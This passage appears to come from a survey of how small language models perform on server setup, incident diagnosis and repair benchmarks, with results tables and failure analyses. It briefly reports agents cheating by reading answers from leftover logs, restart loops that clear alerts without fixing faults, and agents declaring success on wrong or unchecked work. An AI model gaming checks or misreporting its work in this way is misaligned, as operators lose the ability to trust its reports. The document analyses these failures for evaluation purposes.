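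More recently, HerAgent raised success on SetupBench from 46.3% to 70.4%, but Li and colleagues used only the benchmark's 54 repository tasks, which may not involve a database or a background service. Their results with GPT-5.4 also count a task as solved if any of three runs succeeded, which is too lenient a standard for a live server.

### Starting a service from written instructions

*ABC-Bench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on small models and running services. It has 224 tasks from the back end of web applications, the part that runs on a server and answers requests. In each task, the agent has to write a missing piece of the application, and in 92 of them it also has to set up the environment and write the instructions for starting the service.

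The agent works in one container. When it finishes, the benchmark builds a second container from the agent's code and configuration, starts the service there and sends it HTTP requests. A server left running in the first container doesn't affect the result. The files must contain everything the service needs, so this comes close to testing whether the service would survive a restart, although the benchmark doesn't restart a machine.

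Yang and colleagues also checked their tests by requiring the requests to succeed against the original application and fail without the missing piece, so a service that merely starts shouldn't pass.

| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| *Small models* | |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 28.6% |
| Nex-N1-32B | 34.5% |
| *Larger open-weight models* | |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B | 43.1% |
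| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.1% |
| *Hosted models* | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% |
| GPT-5 | 49.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.2% |

These are averages over three attempts per task, all in OpenHands. Training made a large difference at the same size. Nex-N1-32B, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for agent work, passed almost four times as many tasks as the original and also beat the much more prominent Gemini 2.5 Pro.

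The overall scores mix programming with operations, so Yang and colleagues looked separately at the 92 tasks that include environment setup. They measured how often the service started and how often the started services passed the functional tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started about 78% of the services, and about 80% of those passed, for an overall success rate of roughly 62%. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each started fewer than half, but more than 80% of those passed. Qwen3-8B started fewer than 20%, so it would have failed more than 80% of these tasks even if all its code had been perfect.

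GPT-5's result is surprising because Yang and colleagues built the tasks with an agent that ran on GPT-5, and that agent had already got every one of these applications running. However, the agent had the complete application to work with, and the team kept only the repositories where it succeeded. Starting a service once is evidently much easier than starting it reliably.

Qwen3-8B also tended to stop early, after about 10 turns, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged more than 60. Models that made longer attempts tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.87). Stronger models may have more useful things left to try, so forcing a weak model to continue wouldn't necessarily help.

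Yang and colleagues tested the small models only in OpenHands, so a plainer harness could have raised or lowered their scores. OpenHands seems to hold small models back on Terminal-Bench tasks, but on ABC-Bench it was the best of three harnesses for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5 scored about 50% in OpenHands and under 20% in mini-SWE-agent.

### System administration scores from nine tasks

Terminal-Bench includes system administration tasks, but most papers report only an overall score. Pi and colleagues fine-tuned three Qwen3 models on recorded terminal work to make the Nemotron-Terminal family, and they report Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores by category. Their percentages for the nine system administration tasks are consistent with five attempts at each task, or 45 attempts per model.

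| Model | System administration | Successes in 45 attempts | All 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 6 | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.7% | 3 | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.7% | 3 | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 22.2% | 10 | 13.0% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-14B | 28.9% | 13 | 20.2% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-32B | 31.1% | 14 | 27.4% |

All six models did better at system administration than on the benchmark as a whole. Qwen3-8B succeeded in only 11 of its 445 attempts, and six of those 11 were in this category. So the category isn't unusually hard for small models, although its nine tasks are too few to show that system administration in general is easier for them than other work.

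The order of the models is even less reliable. Qwen3-8B scored twice as high as Qwen3-32B, but the difference is three successful attempts, which could all come from a single task that only one of them can do. The two larger Nemotron-Terminal models differ by one attempt. A score of 31% on nine tasks with five attempts each has a standard error of 7 to 15 points, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. The gains from training are more believable, because all three sizes improved.

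Other categories are even smaller. Pi and colleagues list four tasks on file operations, three on debugging and one on querying data. Nemotron-Terminal-32B's 60% on data querying means it solved that one task in three of five attempts. ABC-Bench also seems to have few Rust tasks. All four small models scored zero on them, but judging by the percentages, there were only four.

The Nemotron-Terminal scores may also depend on generous time limits. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured 21.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model on version 2.0 under the normal limits, compared with the published 27.4%. Based on other people's attempts to reproduce the result, the paper concluded that getting close to the published score requires about 16 times the normal limit. If so, reaching the 31% for system administration probably requires extra time too.

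Peng and colleagues report their own models' results as overall scores, but they also tried removing one kind of training task at a time. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without the system administration tasks, its score on Terminal Bench Pro, a benchmark with a more even mix of subjects, fell from 21.5% to 16.0%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where system administration is a tenth of the tasks, the score rose from 4.8% to 7.9%. The rise is less than three tasks and could be chance. The drop is larger and in the expected direction, but it could also be partly chance. A developer who looked only at version 2.0 might have concluded that practice in system administration was useless.

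### Tasks that some test systems can't run

Some published averages leave out part of this work. Ivison and colleagues dropped some administration tasks from their tests because of the rootless system they used, which lets researchers run containers on shared computers without administrator rights. Inside the container, the agent appears to be the administrator (called root on Linux), but the host computer still treats it as an ordinary user.

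That is enough for installing most software, but it can break a service that has to switch between accounts. The remote-login server OpenSSH passes each new connection to a process that runs under a separate account with almost no rights, so an attacker who takes over that process gains little. The switch to that account failed in the rootless system, so the Git server task in version 2.1 couldn't run reliably there, whatever the agent did.

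The lost task was useful for comparing agents. Across all the agents Buchanan and colleagues tested, an average of 46.7% of attempts at it succeeded on version 2.0 and 50.0% on version 2.1. Testers can learn more about the differences between agents from a task with a success rate near half than from one that nearly all agents pass or fail.

One of the Lite tasks that Ivison and colleagues left out involved MLflow, a service for tracking machine-learning models. Their version 2.0 scores cover all 89 tasks, so they are the better choice for a reader who wants the full set of operational work, even though version 2.1 has better tests.

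The same limitation can affect training. Pi and colleagues ran some of their training tasks in a rootless system and accepted occasional failures in order to work at scale. Ivison and colleagues also trained their models in a rootless system. Their models could practise installing packages and writing configuration files there, but probably got less practice with services like OpenSSH that need real administrator rights.

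## Can a small model find out why a system failed and repair it?

A service that an agent has set up correctly can still fail months later, when a disk fills up or an update changes a setting the service relied on. Handling such a failure means noticing the problem, locating the faulty part, identifying the cause, and then applying a repair that lasts.

Small models have become fairly good at locating faults from saved records. In May 2026, Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 37% on a test of cloud failures where the best model scored 47%. Small models have done much worse at repairing running systems. A 14-billion-parameter model from 2025 repaired about 23% of faults, compared with 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. There seem to be no scores for small models from 2026 on repairing running systems, so it is unclear how much of that gap remains.

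### A failure two steps from its cause

Suppose that customers of an online shop (an invented one) see "500 Internal Server Error" when they place an order. An agent investigates:

| Command | What it shows |
|---|---|
| `tail /var/log/shop/app.log` | database on port 5432: connection refused |
| `tail /var/log/postgresql/main.log` | could not write to file: no space left on device |
| `df -h` | the disk is 100% full |
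| `du -sh /var/*` | `/var/backups` takes up 410 GB |
| `cat /etc/cron.d/backup` | every night, save a copy to `/var/backups` and delete week-old copies from `/var/backup` |

The shop's application shows an error only because the database has stopped, and the database has stopped because it can't write to the disk. The underlying fault is in the backup job, which never deletes old copies because a missing "s" makes it look for them in the wrong folder.

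Restarting the application changes nothing. Deleting one old backup and restarting the database brings the shop back, but only until later backups fill the disk again. A lasting repair also requires correcting the folder name.

Some attempted repairs would make the problem worse. PostgreSQL needs the files in its `pg_wal` folder to recover from a crash. The folder can grow large and looks like a store of old logs, so an agent could empty it to free up space and permanently lose orders.

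In this example, the customers noticed the fault. Two older small models did poorly at noticing faults in *TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for spotting abnormal entries in system logs. Mistral-Small-22B had an average F1 score of 0.644 across four sets of logs, and Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.560. F1 combines missed faults and false alarms into one number, and a perfect detector scores 1. However, an ordinary script that places a test order every minute would have caught the shop's failure without any AI.

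### Finding the cause in saved records

Most tests of diagnosis use Kubernetes, a system that runs an application's containers across a group of machines and restarts or moves them when they fail. ITBench, an IBM-led collection of IT tasks, includes Kubernetes incidents. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) turns them into 59 diagnosis tasks. Each task gives the agent files containing the alerts, logs, performance measurements, request records and configuration from one incident. The agent searches the files with shell commands for up to 100 turns, then submits a list of the components it identifies as the cause. It can't change the system or run new checks on it.

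In one public task, users couldn't reach a website's front end. The alerts showed the time of the incident, and the logs and request records narrowed the problem to traffic into the front end. The correct answer was a network rule in the configuration files that blocked all of the front end's ports.

An attempt scores 0 if the agent misses any of the true causes. Otherwise,

score = true causes listed ÷ all components listed.

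An agent scores 1 if it submits only the network rule, 0.5 if it submits both the rule and the front end, and 0 if it submits only the front end. The published figure is an average over three attempts at each task.

In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led ITBench-AA with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46%. Gemma 4 31B scored 37%, one point below the much larger DeepSeek V4 Pro and seven above Google's own Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemma cost $0.14 per task, while Opus 4.7 cost $5.38. With 59 tasks, the standard error of the difference between Gemma and Opus could be as high as 9 points, so even their 10-point gap is uncertain. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* had GPT-5.6 Sol in first place with 56.2%, 19 points above Gemma's score in May.

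The scoring rule may have helped Gemma. Artificial Analysis and IBM found that models lost points when they investigated for too long, because they tended to list side effects of the fault or the tool that had injected it. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 83 turns per task, Gemma 58 and GPT-5.5 31. Every model ran in the same harness, which matters because prompts can be tuned to this kind of test. *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents* (2026) reports that most of its system's gain on ITBench snapshots came from prompt tuning.

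Newer small models are probably much better at diagnosis than those of 2025. On *RCA Bench*, a benchmark from the monitoring software company Edge Delta, Qwen3-32B scores 0.356 and GPT-OSS-20B scores 0.302. Qwen3.8-27B scores 0.944, the same as Claude Opus 4.8. But the top two models have perfect scores, so the test is too easy to show how far Qwen3.8-27B is behind them.

Edge Delta also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on transcripts of its own investigations. In Edge Delta's *Can a model you host yourself diagnose incidents like a frontier one?*, this model scored 0.95 on 30 of the company's incidents that it hadn't trained on, while GPT-5.5 scored 1.00. Familiarity with the company's systems probably helped, so the score is weak evidence of how the model would do elsewhere. But it suggests that an organisation with good records of past incidents could train its own useful small model.

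OpenRCA is a harder test because its 335 real failures come with 68 GB of records, far more than fits in a model's context, so the agent has to decide what to search for. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports a best early result of about 11%, and *DataTrace* (2026) reports that strong models were still solving well under half of the cases by November 2026. OpenRCA grades only the final answer, while OpenRCA 2.0 also checks the chain of events the agent gives as its explanation. Many of the correct answers turned out to lack support.

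Other snapshot tests show the same weakness. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) lets agents run diagnostic commands on 754 saved incidents and records the evidence they collect. According to its results, as quoted in *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), agents named the right cause 76% of the time but had the evidence to support it only 38% of the time. In the shop example, an agent could correctly guess "full disk" from experience, but it would still need to find the backup job before it could fix the problem.

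Long investigations are also hard for the smallest models. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) tested open models, including Qwen3 at 4 and 32 billion parameters, in several kinds of harness. In one kind, the model writes a plan and then carries it out step by step. Small models often reached the step limit without finishing, and as the workflows became more complex, some results were worse than guessing. A small model might do better with a simpler harness.

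### Repairing a system while it runs

The original *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) let agents try to repair running systems. It tested four models, running each ten times on each of 42 incidents.

| Model | Found the cause | Cleared the alert |
|---|---|---|
| *Small models* | | |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| *Larger models* | | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.1% | 3.3% |
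| GPT-4o | 13.8% | 11.4% |

Granite's 0.2% is one success in 420 attempts. Granite found the cause more often than Llama 3.1 8B but cleared fewer alerts. Both models succeeded so rarely that their ranking means little.

Even these low repair scores may be too high, because an attempt counted as a repair if the alert cleared. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeatedly restarting containers in a simple loop can clear the alert in 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems without fixing the fault.

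AIOpsLab, another benchmark on live Kubernetes systems, scores the four steps separately, which gives a more detailed picture. Most of its 86 tasks involve noticing and locating faults. In *AOI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it to test Qwen3-14B in a harness with three agents. One plans the investigation, the second can only run commands that read the system's state, and the third can change the system, using commands from an approved list.

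| Model and harness | Noticing (32 tasks) | Locating (28) | Naming the cause (13) | Repairing (13) | All 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B in AOI, average of 5 runs | 66.9% | 27.9% | 7.7% | 23.1% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-14B in AOI, solved at least once in 5 runs | 100% | 53.6% | 30.8% | 46.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o mini in AOI, one run | 90.6% | 32.1% | 38.5% | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a simpler harness, one run | 68.8% | 53.6% | 15.4% | 76.9% | 57.0% |

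Qwen3-14B solved 38.6% of the tasks on average, while Sonnet 4.5 solved 57.0% in a single run. Yang and colleagues present Qwen3-14B as beating Sonnet, but they use its best result over five runs, 66.3%. The average is the fairer number for a live server.

Qwen3-14B noticed faults about as well as Sonnet, but it located about half as many and repaired less than a third as many. The difference in repairs is probably too large to be chance, even with 13 tasks. The harness doesn't explain it either, because Qwen3-14B ran in AOI, which is more helpful than the simpler harness Sonnet used. GPT-4o mini repaired 53.8% of faults in AOI and only 7.7% in the simpler harness.

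Sonnet repaired 77% of faults but named the cause in only 15% of cases. The grading may explain part of this gap. Clark and colleagues say that AIOpsLab requires the agent's answer to match a fixed label, and that agents often describe the cause correctly but choose a different label. Sonnet may also have recognised common problems and applied standard remedies, such as restarting or rolling back to an earlier version, without working out what had gone wrong.

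Yang and colleagues then trained the planning agent by reinforcement learning on 23 tasks and tested it on the other 63. Its average score rose from 33.7% to 42.9%, just above Sonnet's 41.3% on the same tasks. But the comparison is biased against Sonnet, because the 23 training tasks all came from the 49 that Sonnet had solved, while all 37 that it had failed stayed in the test. Sonnet scored 57.0% on all 86 tasks.

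Most of the improvement was in detecting faults, where the score rose from 65.5% to 90.9%. The score for locating faults fell slightly. The repair score stayed at 14.3%, compared with 57.1% for Sonnet. The training changed only the agent that plans, and a different agent writes the repair commands, so the result doesn't show that small models can't learn to make repairs. The test also had only seven repair tasks.

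### Creating repair tasks by damaging a working system

A model needs many broken systems to practise on, and people rarely save theirs. Code repositories keep a history of every change, so researchers can return a program to the moment before someone fixed a bug. There is no similar history of installed libraries, settings and system files. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLI-Gym*, get around this by having an agent break a working environment on purpose. The process has six steps:

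1. It starts from a container in which a Python project passes all its tests. Lin and colleagues used 29 projects.
2. A language model reads a sample of the tests and writes instructions for making some of them fail. It also sees the titles of earlier tasks, so that it doesn't keep proposing the same damage.
3. An agent follows the instructions for about 15 minutes, running commands in the container and reading their output.
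4. The harness runs the tests again. If at least one fails, the damaged container becomes a repair task. If all of them pass, the harness discards the attempt.
5. The agent condenses the damage into a container recipe, which recreates the same fault from the healthy container.
6. A language model turns the error messages into a description of the problem, with or without a hint.

The repair agent receives the damaged container and the description, and must make the failing tests pass. A repair always exists because the environment worked before the damage.

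In one task, the first agent overwrote 24 bytes near the start of two shared libraries, `libsqlite3` and `libz`. The files keep their names and sizes, so a directory listing looks normal, but the system can no longer load them. This makes Python imports and some basic Linux commands fail. The visible error is a failed test in the data-analysis package pandas, and no change to the pandas code would fix it.

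The process turned 4,066 sets of instructions into 1,655 tasks. Strong models then attempted the repairs, and Lin and colleagues collected 417 successful trajectories. They kept 291 after removing those with fewer than 20 steps, which were probably too easy, and those in which the agent had cheated, for example by finding the answer in leftover installation logs.

LiberCoder-32B is Qwen3-32B trained on about 48,000 software engineering trajectories and then on the 291 repairs. A 235-billion-parameter model received the same training. All the scores below come from the OpenHands harness.

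| Model | Terminal-Bench 1.0 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| *Small models* | | |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.3% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 26.5% | 12.9% |
| LiberCoder-32B | 38.9% | 19.5% |
| *Larger models* | | |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 25.0% | 18.1% |
| LiberCoder-235B-A22B | 46.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.7% | 42.6% |

Training more than tripled the 32-billion-parameter model's score on both versions. LiberCoder-32B scored within 4 points of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on version 1.0, but solved fewer than half as many tasks as Sonnet on the harder version 2.0.

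The repair trajectories had a large effect for such a small set. On version 1.0, the software engineering data alone raised Qwen3-32B from 10.3% to 22.1%, while the 291 repair trajectories alone raised it to 32.4%. With the number of trajectories fixed at 100, scores also rose when the trajectories came from more projects.

The share of tasks that the 32-billion-parameter model solved at least once in three attempts rose by more than 20 points in both system administration and debugging. These gains are encouraging, though the overall scores don't measure how much the model improved at fixing broken systems.

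Ivison and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the CLI-Gym tasks with reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Its score rose from 20.5% to 24.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 49.4% to 61.6% on the Lite set. The gain on version 2.1 is small enough to be partly chance, and training on most of the other task collections they tried gave better results on that version. One reason may be that CLI-Gym is narrow, with more than 60% of its tasks in software engineering. The tasks are also hard, as Google's Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 41% of attempts on a sample of them, its lowest rate on any of the six collections compared.

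CLI-Gym also differs from many real failures in that the damage is complete before the repair begins and no customers are using the system. The agent has to fix what is broken, but it usually doesn't have to stop it from breaking again. In the shop example, a repair would have to do both, because the backup job would run again the next night.

### Does a good diagnosis lead to a good repair?

Clark and colleagues argue that a snapshot reduces troubleshooting to sorting through logs. An engineer with a live system can form a theory, test it and watch how the system responds. But snapshots are cheap to run, safe and identical for every model, which makes models easier to compare. Snapshot scores predict how well models repair systems only to the extent that models that are good at diagnosing from a snapshot are also good at repair.

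In each of SREGym's 90 problems, an agent submits a diagnosis of a fault in a live Kubernetes system and then tries to repair it. Clark and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, none of which is small. After a correct diagnosis, agents repaired the fault 68% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, the harness and whether the test included unrelated disturbances. After a wrong one, they repaired it 22% to 62% of the time.

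Models are therefore much more likely to repair a fault they have diagnosed correctly, probably in part because some faults are easier both to diagnose and to fix. The gap was widest for Kimi K2.5, the weakest of the three models, which repaired only 22% to 25% of the faults it had misdiagnosed. Small models might show the same pattern, since recovering from a wrong diagnosis means noticing that a repair hasn't worked and thinking of another.

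Recovering by trial and error is also riskier outside a test. With Sonnet 4.6, one harness averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Each failed attempt can leave a change behind, and an agent working from a snapshot never has to deal with the consequences.

A correct diagnosis often doesn't lead to a successful repair. Fu and colleagues cite R2Act, a test in which 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid repair. *Debugging the Debuggers* (2026) found a similar gap in software engineering. Its system, PROBE, examines an AI agent's failed attempt at a task and gives advice for another try. PROBE identified the right cause in 168 of 257 cases, but only 56 of the 257 succeeded.

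A repair also has to last. Incident-Arena, which Fu and colleagues released in October 2026, has 20 incidents in realistic business applications. After the agent finishes, the verifier keeps sending traffic to the application and either restarts the repaired service or triggers the fault again. A shop repair that only deleted one backup would fail this kind of check. The best frontier model passed 64.3% of the time. In 782 of the 1,948 failures, the change was in place when the agent declared the job done but didn't survive the restart or the next trigger.

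The AIOpsLab results are the clearest reason not to rely on small models' diagnosis scores. After training, Qwen3-14B named the cause in 16.7% of the held-out tasks and Sonnet 4.5 in 8.3%, but Sonnet repaired four times as many faults. The exact numbers are unreliable because there were only 12 diagnosis tasks and seven repair tasks. Still, Gemma's 37% on ITBench-AA is better evidence that a small model can tell an administrator where to look than that it can make the repair unsupervised.

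Neither the SREGym study nor the Incident-Arena study included a small model. There also seem to be no AIOpsLab repair scores for Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-27B or Qwen3.8-27B, and no study in which a small model diagnoses incidents from snapshots and then repairs them live.

Nearly all the live tests also use Kubernetes, which can replace a broken container with a fresh copy. A single home server has no such fallback, and its faults can be in the hardware. Clark and colleagues simulated a disk with intermittent read errors. In every run they examined, the agents blamed the application and never suggested checking the disk. No published test seems to cover how small models handle faults like this.

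## What mistakes do models make when they work in a shell?

Agents often fail at shell work because they act on a false assumption about the machine, finish without checking the result, or keep trying a repair that has already failed. A badly formed command is seldom the main reason. Both large and small models make all of these mistakes. Small models seem to repeat themselves more, and one with 8 billion parameters got stuck in loops on 39% of the tasks it never solved. But any comparison is rough, because no published study seems to have applied the same error analysis to small and large models.

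### How a failed attempt unfolds

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of failed attempts, but it covers mostly large models. It examined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Coder 480B, each in the Terminus 2, OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent harnesses. All seven date from 2025, and none is known to fit on a consumer graphics card. The study's 89 tasks come from a pool of 240 Terminal-Bench tasks, so it seems to be a coincidence that Terminal-Bench 2.0 also has 89. Of the 1,794 attempts, 1,184 failed.

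Claude Opus 4.6 first drafted an account of each failure, with evidence from the trajectory. Two people then read the whole trajectory separately and settled the labels. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the label. For each failed attempt they marked three points:

- the decisive error, meaning the one that led to the eventual failure;
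- the lock-in, after which the agent never got back on course;
- the first visible sign that something was wrong.

In one attempt, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing Git repository. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into its folder. The command printed nothing, which is normal when a move succeeds, so the agent assumed it had worked, but it was still in the folder where it had started. (If the search found no repository, the command would have amounted to "move to the current folder", which always succeeds.) By step 6 the agent had settled on the wrong folder, and it wrote every page of the site there. The first sign of the mistake came at step 23, when Git printed "not a git repository". Running `pwd`, which prints the current folder, would have exposed the mistake at step 3.

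The fault in this attempt took longer to show than in most. Across all failed attempts, which had a median length of 27 steps, the median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in at about step 12 and the median visible sign at about step 16. Agents usually had little time to correct themselves, because the median gap between the decisive error and the lock-in was one step. In 239 attempts, though, the agent had more than ten steps in which it could have recovered.

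The annotators placed these points in hindsight, and a lock-in means only that this agent didn't recover; another agent might have. The study also leaves out attempts that ran out of time, so it probably covers a smaller share of failures for small models than for larger ones. Buchanan and colleagues found that timeouts were the main cause of failure for the weakest agents on version 2.1, including two small models.

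A second model watching the first would catch few of these failures early. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of a trajectory and asked whether the attempt had already locked in. It recognised 18.2% of locked-in attempts when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's requirements. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the lock-in. Someone running everything at home would probably have to use a weaker model as the monitor.

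### False beliefs about the machine

The same annotators gave each decisive error a cause.

| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Acted on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| Lacked knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Chose a sound approach but carried it out wrongly | 8.8% |
| Something outside the agent's control | 8.8% |
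| Misread a command's output | 4.4% |
| Carried on despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acted before a basic check | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

Assumptions, forgotten requirements, misread output, ignored evidence and hasty actions together make up 57.9% of the failures. Zhao and colleagues argue that in all of these the agent had the information it needed and misused it. This was the largest group of failures in all 21 combinations of model and harness, ranging from 44% to 80%.

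One of their cases is ordinary system administration. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder, `/srv/shared`, whose permissions new files would inherit. It began with `sudo`, a program that runs a command as administrator, and the shell replied "sudo: not found". Containers often leave `sudo` out because the user inside is already the administrator. The agent decided that it might lack administrator rights, and next typed:

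`mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`

The shell again printed "sudo: not found". Because `&&` runs the second command only if the first succeeds, this error meant that the folder now existed. The agent instead concluded that it had no permission to create the folder, and built a copy inside its home folder. At the end it checked the permissions on the copy and found them all in place. This check missed the mistake because it relied on the same false belief as the work.

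In separate measurements, Bin and colleagues found almost no badly formed commands when they ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in mini-SWE-agent. They searched the error messages for signs of wrong syntax, missing programs, wrong paths and bad arguments. The share of commands with such an error rounded to 0.0% on Terminal-Bench, SetupBench and LongCLI-Bench, a test of long programming tasks. That is suspiciously low, since even experienced administrators mistype paths, so the search may have missed some errors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is also a large model, and small ones may make more formatting mistakes in harnesses that require a complicated reply.

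Missing knowledge probably matters more for small models than the table suggests. In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) analysed the failures of a Qwen3-8B model they had trained for terminal work. Many of its wrong answers were in specialised fields such as code-breaking and bioinformatics, and they judged that the model didn't know these subjects. A model has the same problem when it doesn't know which package contains a missing library, and reading the output more carefully won't give it the name.

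### Stopping without checking the result

Bin and colleagues found final checks in only 36.6% of SetupBench tasks, 29.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks and 23.8% of LongCLI-Bench tasks (five of 21). They label the Terminal-Bench tasks as version 2.1 but count 241 of them, so they may have used an older, larger set.

An attempt can still succeed without a final check. The agent solved 52.6% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, and at least 23% of all tasks ended in success with no final check that the search could detect. On SetupBench, the figure is at least 22%. In some of these attempts, the agent may have checked its work earlier and then changed nothing important. The figures show that agents often rely on earlier evidence, but not how many failures a final check would have prevented.

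Small models stop too early. Gandhi and colleagues looked at the 77 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 that their 8-billion-parameter model never solved in five attempts. In 49% of them, the model ended the work itself with a wrong solution. *Terminal-World* (2026) describes the same habit in a 32-billion-parameter model, which declared tasks complete based on superficial feedback. Most of the failures in zhiyuanhusf's log of Qwen3.6-27B's runs also ended with the model declaring success, which suggests that newer small models still have this problem.

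Larger models also stop before the task is done. On DeployBench, where Wang and colleagues tested no small models, more than half of the failed attempts ended because the agent stopped. The task and the time limit seem to matter at least as much as the model's size. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), which gives agents 90 minutes for much longer tasks, 518 of 660 unsolved attempts ran out of time while the agent was still working. On average, these timed-out attempts were far from complete, earning partial credit of between 0.10 and 0.35 out of 1, depending on the model.

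Checking the main result can also miss a smaller requirement. *T1* (2026) compares an agent before and after reinforcement learning on a task to write one file that runs as both Python and C. Both versions wrote a correct program, tested it on the same Fibonacci numbers and gave nearly identical final reports. The earlier version failed because it skipped one cleanup command, presumably to remove something its own tests had left behind. Some programs load every file in a configuration folder, so a leftover test file there can change how a server behaves, though it would be harmless in most other folders.

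### Repeating a failed installation

In one trajectory that Bin and colleagues describe, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to install an image-processing package called MAGSAC. It tried one build after another, and 38.5% of its commands for managing the environment ended with an error, compared with 12.5% across the Terminal-Bench tasks. The agent never tried to load the package from Python. When the verifier tried to load it, Python returned the error "No module named 'pymagsac'".

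A large model wrote that trajectory, but the highest reported rate of repetition comes from a small one. Of the 77 tasks that the model in Gandhi and colleagues' study never solved, 30 involved loops in which it issued the same sequence of commands again and again. In 20 it reached the limit of 64 turns, and 11 tasks showed both problems. They also measured the variety of the commands after the first error:

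variety = different commands ÷ all commands.

After the first error, the number of different commands averaged 49% of the total run in successful attempts and 18% in looping failures. For an agent that ran 50 commands, that is about 25 different ones in a successful attempt and 9 in a looping failure.

For comparison, Zhao and colleagues found that in 15% of failed attempts, their mostly large models mainly repeated the same approach after the lock-in. In another 24%, the agent detected a problem and tried various repairs, but for the wrong cause. These misdirected repairs took up 39% of all steps after lock-in, more than any other behaviour. So the larger models may get stuck nearly as often but try a wider variety of approaches.

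The gap between 39% and 15% probably exaggerates the difference in looping. Gandhi's team counted any task with a loop, while Zhao's team assigned each attempt to the one behaviour that took up most of its remaining steps. The 8-billion-parameter model had also trained on attempts of at most 16 turns but was given 64 in the test. When its context filled up, the harness condensed the history into a list of past commands, which may have removed the error messages explaining why commands failed. The model builds on Qwen3-8B, and newer small models may loop much less, but nobody seems to have published a count.

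An agent stuck in a loop can run about as many commands as one that solves the task. In another pair of attempts from *T1*, both versions of the agent had to build an old graphics program, POV-Ray 2.2, and both found that the usual download site no longer had it. The earlier version stuck with its failing approach, while the later one switched to a different site and finished the build. They ran 86 and 92 commands.

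Retrying helped a weak model considerably in tests by Peng and colleagues. On Terminal-Bench 1.0, an untrained 30-billion-parameter model solved 17% of tasks in a single attempt and 29% at least once in four attempts. After training, those figures were 24% and 40%. The trained model gained more percentage points from the extra attempts, but the untrained one gained slightly more relative to its single-attempt score. These results only weakly support the paper's suggestion that starting again doesn't help weak models much because each new attempt reproduces the same failure. This matters to anyone who can restore a snapshot and let the model try again after a failed installation.

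Recovering from an error within the same attempt is harder. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to recover from its own failures and sorted its errors on Terminal-Bench 2.0 into five types. A language model judged whether the agent had recovered from each error, and people checked the verdicts. The agent recovered at most 32% of the time from each of four types, which were errors in planning, implementation, verification, and managing time or other resources. It did better only with the fifth type, misused commands, probably because the shell reports those immediately.

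Rates this low may not be peculiar to small models. In Zhao and colleagues' study, 71% of the 610 successful attempts included at least one error that the agent had overcome, or about 433 attempts. Adding the 1,184 failures gives roughly 1,617 attempts with an error, of which

433 ÷ 1,617 ≈ 27%

ended in success. The two studies define and count errors differently, so the similarity could be accidental. But it is a reason to doubt that large models from 2025 were much better at recovering once they had gone wrong. Their advantage may lie more in making fewer serious errors to begin with.

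*TermiGen* (Zhu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why small models recover poorly from mistakes. Developers usually train them on expert trajectories, which rarely contain the simple mistakes that small models make. A model can therefore learn what a successful attempt looks like without ever seeing how to correct such mistakes.

### Waiting for input and losing track of changes

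Some commands don't finish until the user types something. An installer may ask for confirmation, and a text editor stays open until someone closes it. The shell itself can also wait, for example when an agent writes a file this way:

```
cat > app.conf << END
port = 8080
END
```

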